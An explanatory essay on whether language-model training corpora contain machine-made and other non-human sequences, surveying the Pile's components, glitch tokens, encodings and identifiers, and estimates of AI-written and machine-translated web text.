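# Do language models' training data already contain machine-made and other non-human sequences?

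## Why does it matter whether training text includes sequences no person composed?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every symbol that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of existing text, the pretraining corpus, by adjusting its weights (the numbers inside it) so that it gives a higher probability to the symbol that actually followed. People wrote most of that text. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, gives Wikipedia pages and chat room conversations as typical examples. But a corpus can also contain server logs, tables of instrument readings and long strings of encoded data, where a machine or a physical process determined what came next.

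If training text includes sequences no person composed, some experiments become harder to interpret. Researchers sometimes give a model part of such a sequence, for example the brightness values of an image or the output of an arbitrary rule for arranging symbols, and measure how well it predicts the rest. A model that only imitates human writers should do badly, since no human writer would know how to continue the sequence. Success therefore seems to be evidence of a more general ability, but the model may have been trained on many machine-made sequences and could be imitating those instead.

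### Tokens, bits and learning from the prompt

Models read text in tokens, units that usually cover a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a few digits. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from If Anyone Builds It, has a good example of what predicting the next token involves. A hospital report describes a patient who became confused and shaky on the third day, and is about to describe the level of ammonia in the patient's blood. The next word is probably "elevated" or "normal". Suppose a model gives "elevated" a probability of 0.8, "normal" 0.15, and everything else a combined 0.05.

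The usual score for such a prediction is the log loss, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the report goes on with "elevated", the model loses 0.32 bits; if with "normal", 2.7 bits. Over a whole passage of n tokens the log loss is the average:

L = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A lower L is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 to the power L. A perplexity of 12.5 corresponds to about 3.6 bits per token.

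The lowest average loss a predictor can reach is the entropy rate of the generator, meaning the rule or process that produces the sequence. For a fair coin, this is one bit per toss. In the sequence 1 3 4 0 4 4 1 5 6 4 3, each digit from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it, minus 7 if the sum is 7 or more. The next digit must therefore be 0, and a predictor that uses the rule can reach zero loss on every digit after the second. A predictor that gives equal probability to each digit from 0 to 6 has a loss of about 2.8 bits per digit.

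If a model's loss starts near 2.8 bits on this string and falls towards zero as the string goes on, the model has learned something from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is less certain what the model has learned, because the string repeats after sixteen digits and from then on a model can predict it perfectly by copying.

### Three accounts of what a model has learned

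On the human-imitation account, a model predicts only what a person would write next. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which AI systems learn from rewards by trial and error), holds a similar view. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that language models mimic people who have a model of the world but don't have one themselves: "They have the ability to predict what a person would say." He thinks they cannot predict what will happen. Patel objected that next-token prediction is already a prediction about what comes next. Sutton answered that in choosing the next token, the model takes an action, deciding what to say, and does not predict how the world will respond. His answer fits a chatbot in conversation better than it fits pretraining. When the corpus contains a hospital report, for example, the ammonia level written there depends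 on the patient's blood, and training scores the model on its prediction of that text.

If the human-imitation account is right, a model's loss on a non-human test should stay about where it would be if a person were making up the continuation. That could still be a good performance. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) points out that people tend to write about what they know, so a model of typical answers will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on bugs. Such a model might well continue the digits above as a mathematician would. Testing the account therefore requires sequences that even experts would not write out correctly, which is why pixel values are more useful than textbook series. The same essay also suggests that a model trained on people's astronomical records could recover cycles the observers had missed. Imitation would explain very little of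 that result, since nobody had written the cycles down.

According to the corpus-imitation account, a model reproduces the kinds of pattern its corpus contained, whoever or whatever made them. Krishnan takes a view of this sort in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, writing that models feel like engines of understanding but "behave like over-fit pattern-fitters". An over-fit model fits its training examples too closely to do well on anything else. If this account is right, a model should do well on familiar kinds of non-human sequence and badly on unfamiliar ones.

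The difficulty is that the word "kind" is vague. *Against LLM Reductionism* argues that people mean different things when they call a model "just" a pattern matcher, and that the phrase leaves readers believing that models are not improving on tasks unlike their training data. In non-human tests, if the digit rule above counts as the same kind of pattern as any other arithmetic on the internet, then almost every success counts as corpus imitation and no experiment could be evidence against the claim. Anyone testing the claim therefore has to specify beforehand which patterns count as familiar.

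On the general-prediction account, a model can infer regularities from its context that its corpus did not contain. Its loss should then fall towards the entropy rate as the prompt grows, for unfamiliar generators as well as familiar ones. The loss need not fall for every generator, because some have a simple rule that no feasible amount of computation will recover from the output.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

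Such generators are central to a well-known argument against the idea that human text caps a model at human ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) suggested that the internet probably contains a list of triples, each giving the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) A person, or more likely a person's script, would have made that line by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model reads from left to right, so it has to assign a probability to 89 after seeing only 8633, and to do that well it must factor 8633.

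There are 21 two-digit primes. A predictor that can't factor and assigns equal probability to each of them loses about 4.4 bits on the first prime. A predictor that can factor loses almost nothing, provided the list always puts the smaller prime first. Division then gives the third number. Multiplying primes of several hundred digits is still quick, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. The prediction is hard because the product comes first in the line. If the primes came first, the model would only have to multiply.

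Yudkowsky's other example is a list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext. A hash function quickly turns any string into a scrambled-looking string of fixed length, and for a good function there is no practical way to recover the original string. The list is therefore trivial to produce, but predicting it perfectly would require breaking the function.

He said he did not expect GPT to manage this for large primes. He argued that predicting a generator's output can require more ability than the generator has, and he extended the argument to the results sections of scientific papers and to news reports, where the writer only records what happened. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter from the summer of 2026, restates the argument using the example of doctors who write up cases of a disease they do not understand. A doctor can record that a bat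 farmer came in with a cough and later ran a fever without having a theory of the disease, but predicting the fever reliably might require one.

The two mathematical examples are also non-human sequences in ordinary web text. A person may have posted these lists, but arithmetic or a hash function determined the digits that are hard for a model to predict. A model trained on such lists already has to predict more than what people do.

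*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) measured the gap between writing and predicting. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages of web text, and were right 29 per cent of the time on average. GPT-3 (2020) scored 56 per cent. A far smaller model also beat every participant, though people wrote more coherent prose than models of that size. Part of the difference may arise because tokens are odd units to guess, since the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. The result shows that guessing and composing are separate skills. It does not favour any of the three accounts, because a model could beat people at guessing human text and still have learned only human text.

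Yudkowsky's critics mostly accepted that performance on the task isn't limited to human ability, but they disputed what he concluded from this. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, replied under the post that the existence of very hard predictions "does not inform us about what GPT-x will learn". A model has limited capacity, and training uses it where it reduces the loss most easily. On a list of hashes, the easy improvements come from learning what a hash looks like (in the common notation each character is one of sixteen, so 4 bits each) and which plaintexts are common. Any further improvement requires breaking the hash function, and coming close to breaking it reduces the loss very little.

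Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, made the same point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games has shown no sign of doing this, so we learn nothing about the program by calling its task "super hard". Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking to work out what a person would say, or does it by predicting the steps of a person's reasoning. One could test this by asking the model to forecast a news event directly, and then to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step towards a forecast. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. He expected this to remain an empirical question for a long while.

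Later reviews collected with *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* object that its title makes a claim about what the models are, while its examples concern only the task they train on. Yudkowsky has since described his target more narrowly, as the claim that training on human text cannot produce abilities humans lack. His argument against that claim seems sound. It neither supports nor undermines any of the three accounts, because they all concern what training actually put into the weights, which has to be found by testing a model.

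### The contamination objection cuts two ways

Contamination is the presence of test material, or material closely similar to it, in the training data. Testers may not expect it. The digit string above is the Lucas numbers, a series closely related to the Fibonacci numbers, with each number replaced by its remainder after division by 7. A tester could mistake it for a string invented for the test, but if anyone has ever posted a table of those remainders, a future training corpus could contain the whole test.

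How much this damages a test depends on likelihood ratios. Each ratio is the probability of success if one account is true, divided by the probability of success if a rival is true. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Account | Chance of success if the corpus held the pattern | Chance of success if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Human imitation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Corpus imitation | 0.8 | 0.1 |
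| General prediction | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the corpus contained the pattern, the probability of success is 0.9 under general prediction and 0.8 under corpus imitation, a ratio of about 1.1. Someone who began at even odds between the two would end up 53 per cent confident in general prediction, a change hardly large enough to justify the experiment. If the corpus did not contain the pattern, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9, and the same person would end up 90 per cent confident.

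The tester usually does not know whether the pattern was in the corpus, and therefore which column applies. If there is an even chance that it was, a model that only imitates its corpus succeeds with probability 0.45 (half of 0.8 plus half of 0.1), and the ratio drops from 9 to 2. Even a one-in-ten chance lowers the ratio to about 5, so fairly modest doubt about the pattern's absence makes a success much weaker evidence.

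The human-imitation row is different because success still favours corpus imitation over human imitation by 8 to 1 when the pattern is in the corpus. A model that learned to continue server logs by reading server logs may have no general ability, but it is no longer imitating only people. So anyone who explains a success by pointing to machine-made text in the corpus has given up the claim that the model merely predicts what a person would write. Widening that claim to cover everything in the corpus turns it into corpus imitation.

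### When a person typed, chose or published the output

All of this depends on telling non-human sequences from human ones, even though people are involved in producing nearly everything that reaches a corpus. A useful test is what determined the symbols. If a machine or a physical process did, the sequence is non-human, even if a person published it. Thermometer readings that a clerk copies into a ledger are therefore non-human, apart from any rounding or copying errors. If a person makes up "random" digits, the sequence is human even though it has no meaning.

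Cases where a person selects the text are harder to classify. Someone who computes a few million hashes and posts only one that begins with five zeros changes which strings appear in the corpus without altering any characters, and a model could learn that preference. Prose from a language model is also hard to classify. It counts as non-human because a machine produced every token, but its regularities came largely from human writing, so a model's ability to continue it well is little evidence against the view that models imitate humans. The hospital report mixes human and non-human sources within a single sentence, since the doctor chose nearly all of the words but the patient's blood determined whether the last one was "elevated" or "normal".

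## Which non-human sequences does training text contain?

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training text, so most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from open corpora. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes one that the open research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources. It holds 825 GiB of text (a GiB is about a billion bytes, and an English letter takes one byte). Its newest text dates from September 2020, so it can't show what language models have since added to the web. But Gao and colleagues give the size of every component, explain how they processed it and print random samples, so readers can look for machine-made strings directly.

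In *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) call the corpus "human-authored text" and write that they removed all non-textual data, including metadata. This description fits most of the sources, but not every string in them. A program generated one component, and several others contain dates, identifiers or error messages.

| Component | Raw size (GiB) | Share of training bytes | Machine-made material |
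|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 227.12 | 18.11% | Forum templates, error messages, stray escape codes |
| GitHub (program code) | 95.16 | 7.59% | Probably many small generated files and data files |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 90.27 | 14.40% | Section identifiers |
| DM Mathematics (exercises) | 7.75 | 1.24% | Everything |
| Ubuntu IRC (chat logs) | 5.52 | 0.88% | Dates, and probably some automatic messages |
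| Enron Emails | 0.88 | 0.14% | Sending times in quoted messages |

The shares don't follow the raw sizes because a model that goes through the whole Pile once reads some components two or three times.

### Program output

DM Mathematics is the clearest case of machine-made text. DeepMind created it to study whether neural networks can learn to solve arithmetical problems, and a program writes both the questions and the answers. In one item from the random sample in *The Pile*, the question is to find the third derivative of 317297018s³ + 3136s² − 30884s. The answer on the next line is 1903782108, which is six times the first coefficient, since the other terms vanish. A model that can multiply has almost no loss on this answer, while one that has learned only what such answers look like loses about 3.3 bits on each of the ten digits, or 33 bits in all. Yudkowsky's example of text that rewards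 calculation in this way was a list of primes and their products, which he had to suppose was somewhere on the internet. DM Mathematics is a known example, with about a million documents of 8 KiB each. By Gao and colleagues' figures, it makes up 1.2 per cent of the Pile's bytes but about 3.4 per cent of its tokens, because digits break into many short tokens.

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, contains both human and non-human text. Code that a person types is human text, but programmers also use software to generate code, and they store data files next to it. Gao and colleagues collected 630 GiB from popular projects and kept a random 95 GiB. They left out every file larger than 100 kB because most of these were "very repetitive autogenerated source files or data files". This is good evidence that such files are common on GitHub. It also suggests that many smaller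 ones stayed in the corpus, since 100 kB is a fairly generous limit. For example, a year of hourly temperatures, at five characters each, takes up only 44 kB.

Logs are the other main kind of program output. Software writes them as it runs, and people paste them into forums and bug reports when something goes wrong. This line comes from the video game Rocket League, and *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, an investigation of odd entries in GPT-2's vocabulary, reproduces it:

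```
[0187.84] PsyNet: PsyNetRequestQue_X_1 SendRequest ID=PsyNetMessage_X_57 Message=PsyNetMessage_X_57
```

A log like this has several regularities that a model could learn. The number in brackets is probably a clock, so it should never go down. The names come from a short list, and the message number is probably a counter. The last field repeats the one before it, so a model can predict it by copying, even if the game never appeared in its training data.

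The Pile's chat logs, which come from channels about the Ubuntu operating system, contain much less machine-made text than one might expect. Gao and colleagues deleted the timestamps and the system's notices of who had joined, left or changed their name, then put the date at the top of each day's log. Nearly everything in the two printed samples is people talking, but one sample includes a bug's title, package, status and link in a fixed format, which looks like an automatic announcement.

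The Enron emails still contain timestamps in quoted messages, which begin with a line such as "Sunday, December 02, 2001 9:28 PM". The sender's software wrote that line from a clock. The weekday comes first and rules out six of every seven dates, so a predictor that uses the calendar needs about 2.8 fewer bits to encode the date.

Ordinary web pages contain program output too. Gao and colleagues counted every sequence of 13 successive words or symbols in their web text and looked at the thousand most frequent, each of which occurred at least 20,000 times. These included password prompts, large amounts of the markup that controls how a page looks, and error messages from PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

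### Records of natural processes

An hourly temperature record might look like this invented one:

```
06:00 11.2
07:00 11.8
08:00 13.1
09:00 14.7
```

The hours follow a fixed rule, while the temperatures depend on the weather, so each reading is close to the last and the series has a daily cycle. The leading digits are therefore fairly easy to predict, but the final digit is close to random and takes up to 3.3 bits to encode. Other sensor readings have a similar structure, with different cycles and amounts of noise.

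Tables of measurements reach a corpus through scientific papers, weather sites and data files in code repositories. The Pile very plausibly contains them, since it includes 1.26 million physics, mathematics and computing papers as well as biomedical ones, but none of the printed samples from either collection is a table of measurements. Tables from web pages may be scarcer, because Gao and colleagues extracted the text with a tool that discards more than the alternatives do. They note that one alternative often keeps tables intact.

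For DNA the evidence is better. A DNA string uses four letters, as in this invented fragment of a gene:

```
ATGGCTAAAGGTCTGTAA
```

Guessing DNA letters at random gives a loss of 2 bits per letter. Most DNA is hard to predict much better than that, but genes have some structure to learn, since cells read their letters in threes, usually starting at ATG and stopping at TAA, TAG or TGA.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that a small language model represents DNA sequences separately from other inputs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, then split the activity of its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, patterns that each respond to a particular kind of input. The model probably wouldn't have developed a feature for DNA if its training text had contained none, but the feature doesn't show how much DNA there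 was. The model also has a feature for the requests that browsers send to web servers, which is similar evidence that the training text contained this kind of program output.

Protein strings use about twenty letters, one for each amino acid. They probably enter a corpus through the same papers and data files, and it is reasonable to guess that the Pile contains some.

### Encodings

An encoding rewrites data in another alphabet, usually so that it can pass through a system built for text. Hexadecimal writes each byte as two of sixteen symbols, so "cat" becomes 63 61 74. Base64 uses 64 symbols and writes every three bytes as four of them, so "cat" becomes Y2F0. Web addresses keep letters unchanged but replace a space with %20.

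How much a model can learn from an encoded string depends on the original data. Encoded English keeps all the regularities of English, but they are harder to detect. If the original was random or well compressed, the model can learn nothing beyond the encoding's alphabet, and each base64 character carries 6 bits of information.

The same one-layer model that had a feature for DNA had three for base64. Brian Chen noticed that one of them responded strongly to "ICAg", which is three spaces in base64. He decoded every passage that activated the feature, and all of them turned into readable text, mostly program code. So the Pile contains base64 that encodes readable text, and the model had learned to tell it apart from other base64.

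The other two features arose from how the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) divides a string. If "78" is a single token, the token "7" can never come just before the token "8", because the tokenizer would have joined them. A model can therefore predict even random letters and digits slightly better than chance, without finding any pattern in the characters themselves. Testers who use random strings as a baseline need to allow for this.

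Hexadecimal turns up inside ordinary articles. *Glitch Token Catalog* reports searches of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and prints a block of script that was present in many articles, often in the middle of the text. The script hides its words as escape codes, for instance

```
\x63\x6F\x6F\x6B\x69\x65
```

which decodes to "cookie". Decoded in full, the script sends visitors on mobile phones to a different site, so someone probably inserted it without the writers' knowledge. Lower-case letters all have codes that begin with 6 or 7, so a model that has noticed this needs about one bit for the first symbol of each pair instead of four.

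Training text also contains the results of encoding mistakes. When text is saved in one encoding and read in another, one character can become two, and repeated errors can produce very long strings of "ÃÂÃÂ". *Glitch Token Catalog* found over 600,000 of these letters in a few old comments on one website. Gao and colleagues found fragments of broken escape codes in the Pile's web text, such as "&nbsp" (the code for a non-breaking space), each appearing about 264,000 times.

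### Identifiers

Many identifiers have no meaning except that they are different from each other. A UUID, which software uses to label a record or a device, looks like this invented one:

```
3f2b8c1e-7a94-4d06-9e5b-c08d71f2a653
```

In the common random version of a UUID, the hyphens never move, the third group always starts with 4, and the fourth starts with 8, 9, a or b. The remaining 122 bits are random, so even a perfect predictor loses 122 bits the first time a particular UUID appears. If the same UUID appears again later, the predictor may lose almost nothing, because it can copy the earlier one. Commit hashes, the 40-character labels that the program Git gives to saved versions of code, behave in much the same way. They are computed from the contents of the saved version and its history, but a page that mentions a commit seldom includes everything needed to compute the label.

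Product numbers can have more structure. The last digit of a book's 13-digit ISBN is a check digit computed from the others. The first twelve digits are multiplied by 1 and 3 in turn and added up, and the check digit brings the total to a multiple of ten. For 978-0-306-40615-7 the total is 93, so the check digit must be 7. A model that has learned the rule can predict this digit, which saves 3.3 bits per ISBN. In principle, a long list of ISBNs is enough to learn the rule from.

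The Pile's random samples include identifiers that survived the processing. One heading in a biomedical paper reads "Conclusion {#jmrs290-sec-0014}", a label that identifies the journal, article and section. The paper's next section probably has the same label with a slightly higher number. The automatic-looking announcement in the Ubuntu chat contains a seven-digit bug number. This evidence makes the presence of UUIDs and commit hashes only plausible, but it would be surprising if 95 GiB of GitHub files had none, since programmers often store them in configuration files and lists of changes.

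### Prose that programs write

The simplest generated prose is a template that software prints repeatedly. "Select the forum that you want to visit from the selection below" occurs about 180,000 times in the Pile's web text. A person wrote the sentence once, and forum software produced the other copies. A model mainly learns from those copies to reproduce that particular string, which is called memorisation.

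A template with gaps can produce whole encyclopedia articles. Sverker Johansson wrote a program called Lsjbot that creates Wikipedia articles about living things and about places such as rivers, dams and mountains. By 2014 it had written 2.7 million of them, several years before GPT-2, and it involves no language model at all. It worked on the Swedish Wikipedia and on those in Waray and Cebuano, two languages of the Philippines. The Cebuano Wikipedia has more than six million articles, nearly all of which programs started, though it has only a few hundred active users. An article of this type, in English and with invented details, might begin:

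```
Mount Arden is a mountain in Norway. It is 640 metres above sea level.
The average temperature is 2 °C. The warmest month is July, at 12 °C.
```

The template's fixed words become predictable after a few examples. The names and numbers come from a database, and a model can predict them only if it has learned something about the place or about how the facts constrain each other, as height and temperature do. A person wrote the template's words and the figures often come from measurements, so the text mixes human and non-human material, much as the hospital report did. A model that learns Cebuano from that Wikipedia learns it largely from Johansson's templates.

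None of this reached the Pile through its Wikipedia component, which is the English edition as of March 2020. But Wikipedia has used bots since 2002, and some of them use statistical data to start articles about places, so the English text may well include similar prose.

Any large collection of web pages plausibly contains machine translation, but the Pile's documentation doesn't identify any. Human translators worked on the Pile's multilingual European Parliament proceedings, which date from 1996 to 2012. For the video subtitles, Gao and colleagues took only captions that people had written. They made their list of search terms by prompting GPT-3 and filtering its suggestions by hand, so a language model influenced which captions entered the corpus.

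Language-model prose must have been rare in the Pile's web text, which ends in 2020, but newer corpora include it by design. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens that contains raw code files as well as what it calls synthetic and derived code. The derived sets add summaries, tests, commit messages and translations between programming languages, and the synthetic sets include questions with answers, code reviews and educational explanations. Language models presumably wrote most of this, so a commit message in such a corpus may describe a real change to a program but have no human author.

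### Glitch tokens and the text behind GPT-2's vocabulary

The vocabulary of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is an unusual record of text that nobody outside the company can inspect. Before training a model, developers choose its vocabulary of tokens by running byte pair encoding on a large sample of text. This procedure starts with single bytes and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens to the vocabulary as one new token. GPT-2's vocabulary, which GPT-3 shares, has 50,257 entries, 50,000 of them added this way. A long string can only have become a single token if it was frequent in the sample, either on its own or as part of a longer string.

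In *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (January 2023), Rumbelow and Watkins grouped tokens by how language models represent them internally. Odd tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" kept turning up near the centre of the whole set, and GPT-3 often couldn't repeat them when asked. People began to call them glitch tokens. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) define these as tokens that are in the vocabulary but nearly or entirely absent from the model's training text, and note that they occur in many models.

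The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" comes from the username of a Reddit user who belonged to r/counting, a forum where members count upward by posting successive whole numbers. Another token, " davidjl", probably comes from davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts there according to Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. The usernames became tokens because they appeared beside so many posts. People typed these numbers, so the threads aren't non-human in the strict sense, but they are an unusually long and clean example of adding one for a model to learn from.

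*SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces many of the other tokens to machine-made text. "ForgeModLoader" appears in logs from the game Minecraft. Ten tokens come from Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight game, three of which appear in a saved-game file that a player uploaded to report a bug. "isSpecialOrderable" and "quickShipAvailable" are fields in the code for online shop pages. The text used to build GPT-2's vocabulary must therefore have included logs, saved data and product records, in quantities large enough for their strings to outrank many ordinary words.

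Those tokens are much weaker evidence about what GPT-2 itself was trained on. *Glitch Token Catalog* reports a search of 20,610 files from the OpenWebText recreation. The token "UCHIJ", part of a code in Minecraft crash logs, appeared in only five files, and "catentry", from a format for managing inventories, appeared in four. If GPT-2's real training data were similar, much of the machine-made text that shaped the vocabulary was rare or missing there, which would also explain why the tokens behave so strangely. A glitch token is good evidence that a string was common in the vocabulary sample, but also a reason to doubt that it was common in the model's training data.

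*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* attributes a group of glitch tokens to byte pair encoding itself rather than to odd data. The procedure had to create " practition" before it could create " practitioner". Once the longer token existed, the shorter one remained in the vocabulary but appeared only in misspellings and broken lines.

### Code, data and artificial sequences in newer corpora

*Common Corpus* (2025) describes an open collection of about two trillion tokens, far larger than the Pile. Its code section has 203 million documents and 283 billion tokens, and its Open Semantic section has 68 billion tokens. The code averages 3.6 tokens per whitespace-separated string and Open Semantic 2.9, compared with 1.6 for the section of cultural works. A high ratio is a rough sign of symbols, digits and long compound names, but it can also reflect the language of the text. Neither the ratio nor the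 published totals distinguish programs that people typed from generated files or tables.

Some researchers now deliberately include non-human sequences in training. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports experiments in which models train on program-generated integers before they train on ordinary text. One generator produces interleaved brackets of 64 types, in which every bracket that opens must later close. A document contains 2,048 integers separated by spaces. A model trained this way has seen more than human writing, and bracket sequences would not be an unfamiliar pattern to test it with.

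### Pictures and sound written as text

Language models have been tested on images and audio, but there is little documented evidence that their training corpora contain pixel values or sound samples as text. In one of the Pile's samples, from a physics paper, the conversion kept only the caption of a gamma-ray graph, the name of the image file ("norikura.eps") and its width.

Colour codes are a little closer to image data. The token "cffffcc" in GPT-2's vocabulary is part of a code that the game World of Warcraft uses to colour its messages. The full code ends in ffcc00, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a shade of yellow. This is the same information as one pixel contains, but a single pixel doesn't show how neighbouring pixels vary.

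ASCII art arranges characters in rows to form a picture. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* tentatively connects the token "ÛÛ" to it, with an example from GitHub in which the words "multi ripper" are just legible. Each character tends to resemble the one directly above it, which is one line length earlier in the text. Pixel values listed row by row have the same kind of dependence, though a model would still have to transfer the pattern from a few characters to a range of numbers.

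Websites often embed small images in their code as base64 text, so a corpus that keeps the code of web pages probably contains some. Every PNG image encoded this way begins with "iVBORw0KGgo". A model could easily learn that opening, but it would learn little about pictures from the rest, because PNG compression removes most of the regularity that a pixel test measures.

Uncompressed images are the more serious possibility. Some simple formats list each pixel's brightness as an ordinary number, and programmers sometimes keep such files as test data. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels needs about 3 kB, and a greyscale picture of 150 by 150 needs about 90 kB, which is still under the Pile's 100 kB limit for GitHub files. Sound is harder to fit. At roughly six characters per sample, 100 kB holds about two seconds at telephone quality and less than half a second at CD quality. Small pictures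 and short clips could therefore be in the Pile as plain numbers, but this calculation shows only that they would fit.

The best-documented grids are artificial. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to a rule, as one of its generators. The grid is 12 by 12, and each cell has ten possible states. Each patch of four cells is written as a number, so a model that trains on these documents practises predicting successive states of the grid as integers.

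## How much of training text is machine-made, and what does cleaning remove?

No single figure exists for the machine-made share of training text. Researchers count different things, and most recent studies look only for prose written by language models, which leaves out logs, tables and encodings. Developers also discard most of what they collect from the web, so the share in a finished corpus can be quite different from the share online.

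### Pages, documents and tokens

Models train on tokens, but most studies count pages or documents. Suppose a corpus has 990 web pages of 500 tokens each and ten server logs of 50,000 tokens each. The logs are 1 per cent of the documents but just over half of the tokens.

Real collections can be almost as lopsided. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) analysed 7.9 million PDF files from a 2021 Common Crawl snapshot. Common Crawl is a foundation that regularly copies a large part of the public web, and it is the main source of many training corpora. Of the files with any text, 3 per cent held half of the tokens. Files of more than 50 pages made up 5 per cent of the collection and 54 per cent of its text. PDFs are an extreme case, because ordinary web pages vary less in length, but we still can't reliably estimate a share of tokens from a share of documents without knowing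 how long those documents are.

The categories used to label web text are also a problem, because adding them up would not give the share of non-human sequences even if every label were correct. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) released 24 trillion tokens of web text and used a small language model to label each of the 23.6 billion documents by type. One label is "Machine-Generated", but its examples are placeholder text and garbled text. The dataset also has a second set of labels, taken from *Organize the Web* (2025), in which files in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, come under "Structured Data" together with glossaries, which people usually write. *Organize the Web* measures its categories in tokens, but it sorts pages by format and not by what produced them.

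### Prose from language models

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that about 24 per cent of eligible pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited (95 per cent interval 22.9 to 24.4). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

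Programs that detect AI prose make many mistakes, so the researchers had to correct for them. With a single detector, the correction would look like this:

θ = (f − a) / (s − a)

Here θ is the true share of AI pages, f is the share of all pages that the detector flags, a is the share of human pages it flags by mistake, and s is the share of AI pages it catches. On pages entirely in English, the main detector flagged 4.5 per cent of those from before 2022, when there was very little AI prose. On English benchmark texts, it caught about 72.5 per cent of the fully AI-generated ones. If it flags a quarter of all-English pages today, the formula gives θ = (0.25 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 30 per cent. On pages that mix English with another language, it flagged 28.5 per cent of those from before 2022, so the same rate today would not be evidence of AI prose. The full statistical model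 combines two detectors and lets their error rates vary with language, length and type of site.

The assumption about old pages seems safe. A separate commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, and neither was among the 1,593 that the main detector had flagged. The figure for s is less certain because it comes from benchmarks rather than real web pages, and it ranged from 66 to 100 per cent across the English benchmarks. The second detector adds little, since it seems to perform about as well as chance on web pages. The estimate therefore depends largely on one detector, and the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval. The faster growth also depends on the model's assumption that s can change only once after 2021. If AI prose has become easier to detect since then, the model overstates the growth, and if it has become harder, the model understates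 it.

Other estimates are higher. Visokay and colleagues report that the company Graphite found nearly half of the English articles it sampled to be mainly AI-generated, and that a study of the Internet Archive put the share of new English pages with AI text at about 35 per cent by mid-2025. Those studies cover new pages, while a Common Crawl snapshot also contains pages that people wrote long ago. The estimate for August 2026 is also higher for pages entirely in English (32.8 per cent) than for pages with no English (17.0 per cent).

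These numbers are shares of web pages, not of training tokens, so a long page counts the same as a short one. A page that a model only edited also counts the same as one it wrote from scratch. Only the 58 per cent of pages in the snapshots with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words) were eligible. The share of pages with AI text is 29.5 per cent for .com addresses but about 6 per cent for .gov and .edu, so a developer who prefers institutional sites would collect much less AI prose.

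The 24 per cent also leaves out older kinds of machine-made text, such as program output, sensor records, encodings, identifiers and templated prose. The detectors are built to detect the style of a language model, which a temperature table doesn't have. When they do flag older material, the correction removes it. If a forum template set off the detector in 2019, the correction treats that as a false alarm and subtracts the same rate of false alarms from later years. This probably happens fairly often, because the false alarms cluster on particular sites, which suggests that site templates trigger them.

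### Machine text from before chatbots

Other programs were putting large amounts of prose on the web before language models did. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a widely used English corpus drawn from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The website that contributed the most tokens was patents.google.com, where Google publishes machine translations of foreign patents. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require a language other than English. That fraction is an upper bound on the machine-translated share of C4's patents, since some of those offices also accept a translation from the applicant.

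Some of the older patents had passed through two programs. The first converted scanned pages into text, misreading some letters and missing some words, and the second translated the result into English.

In less common languages, machine translation may make up a large part of the web. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, each with at least one translation elsewhere in Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. They found that 57.1 per cent of these sentences belonged to groups of translations covering three or more languages. That figure is a share of sentences that have a translation, not of the whole web. Only 9.4 per cent of English sentences and 17.5 per cent of French ones had any translation, and many of those must be originals rather than translations.

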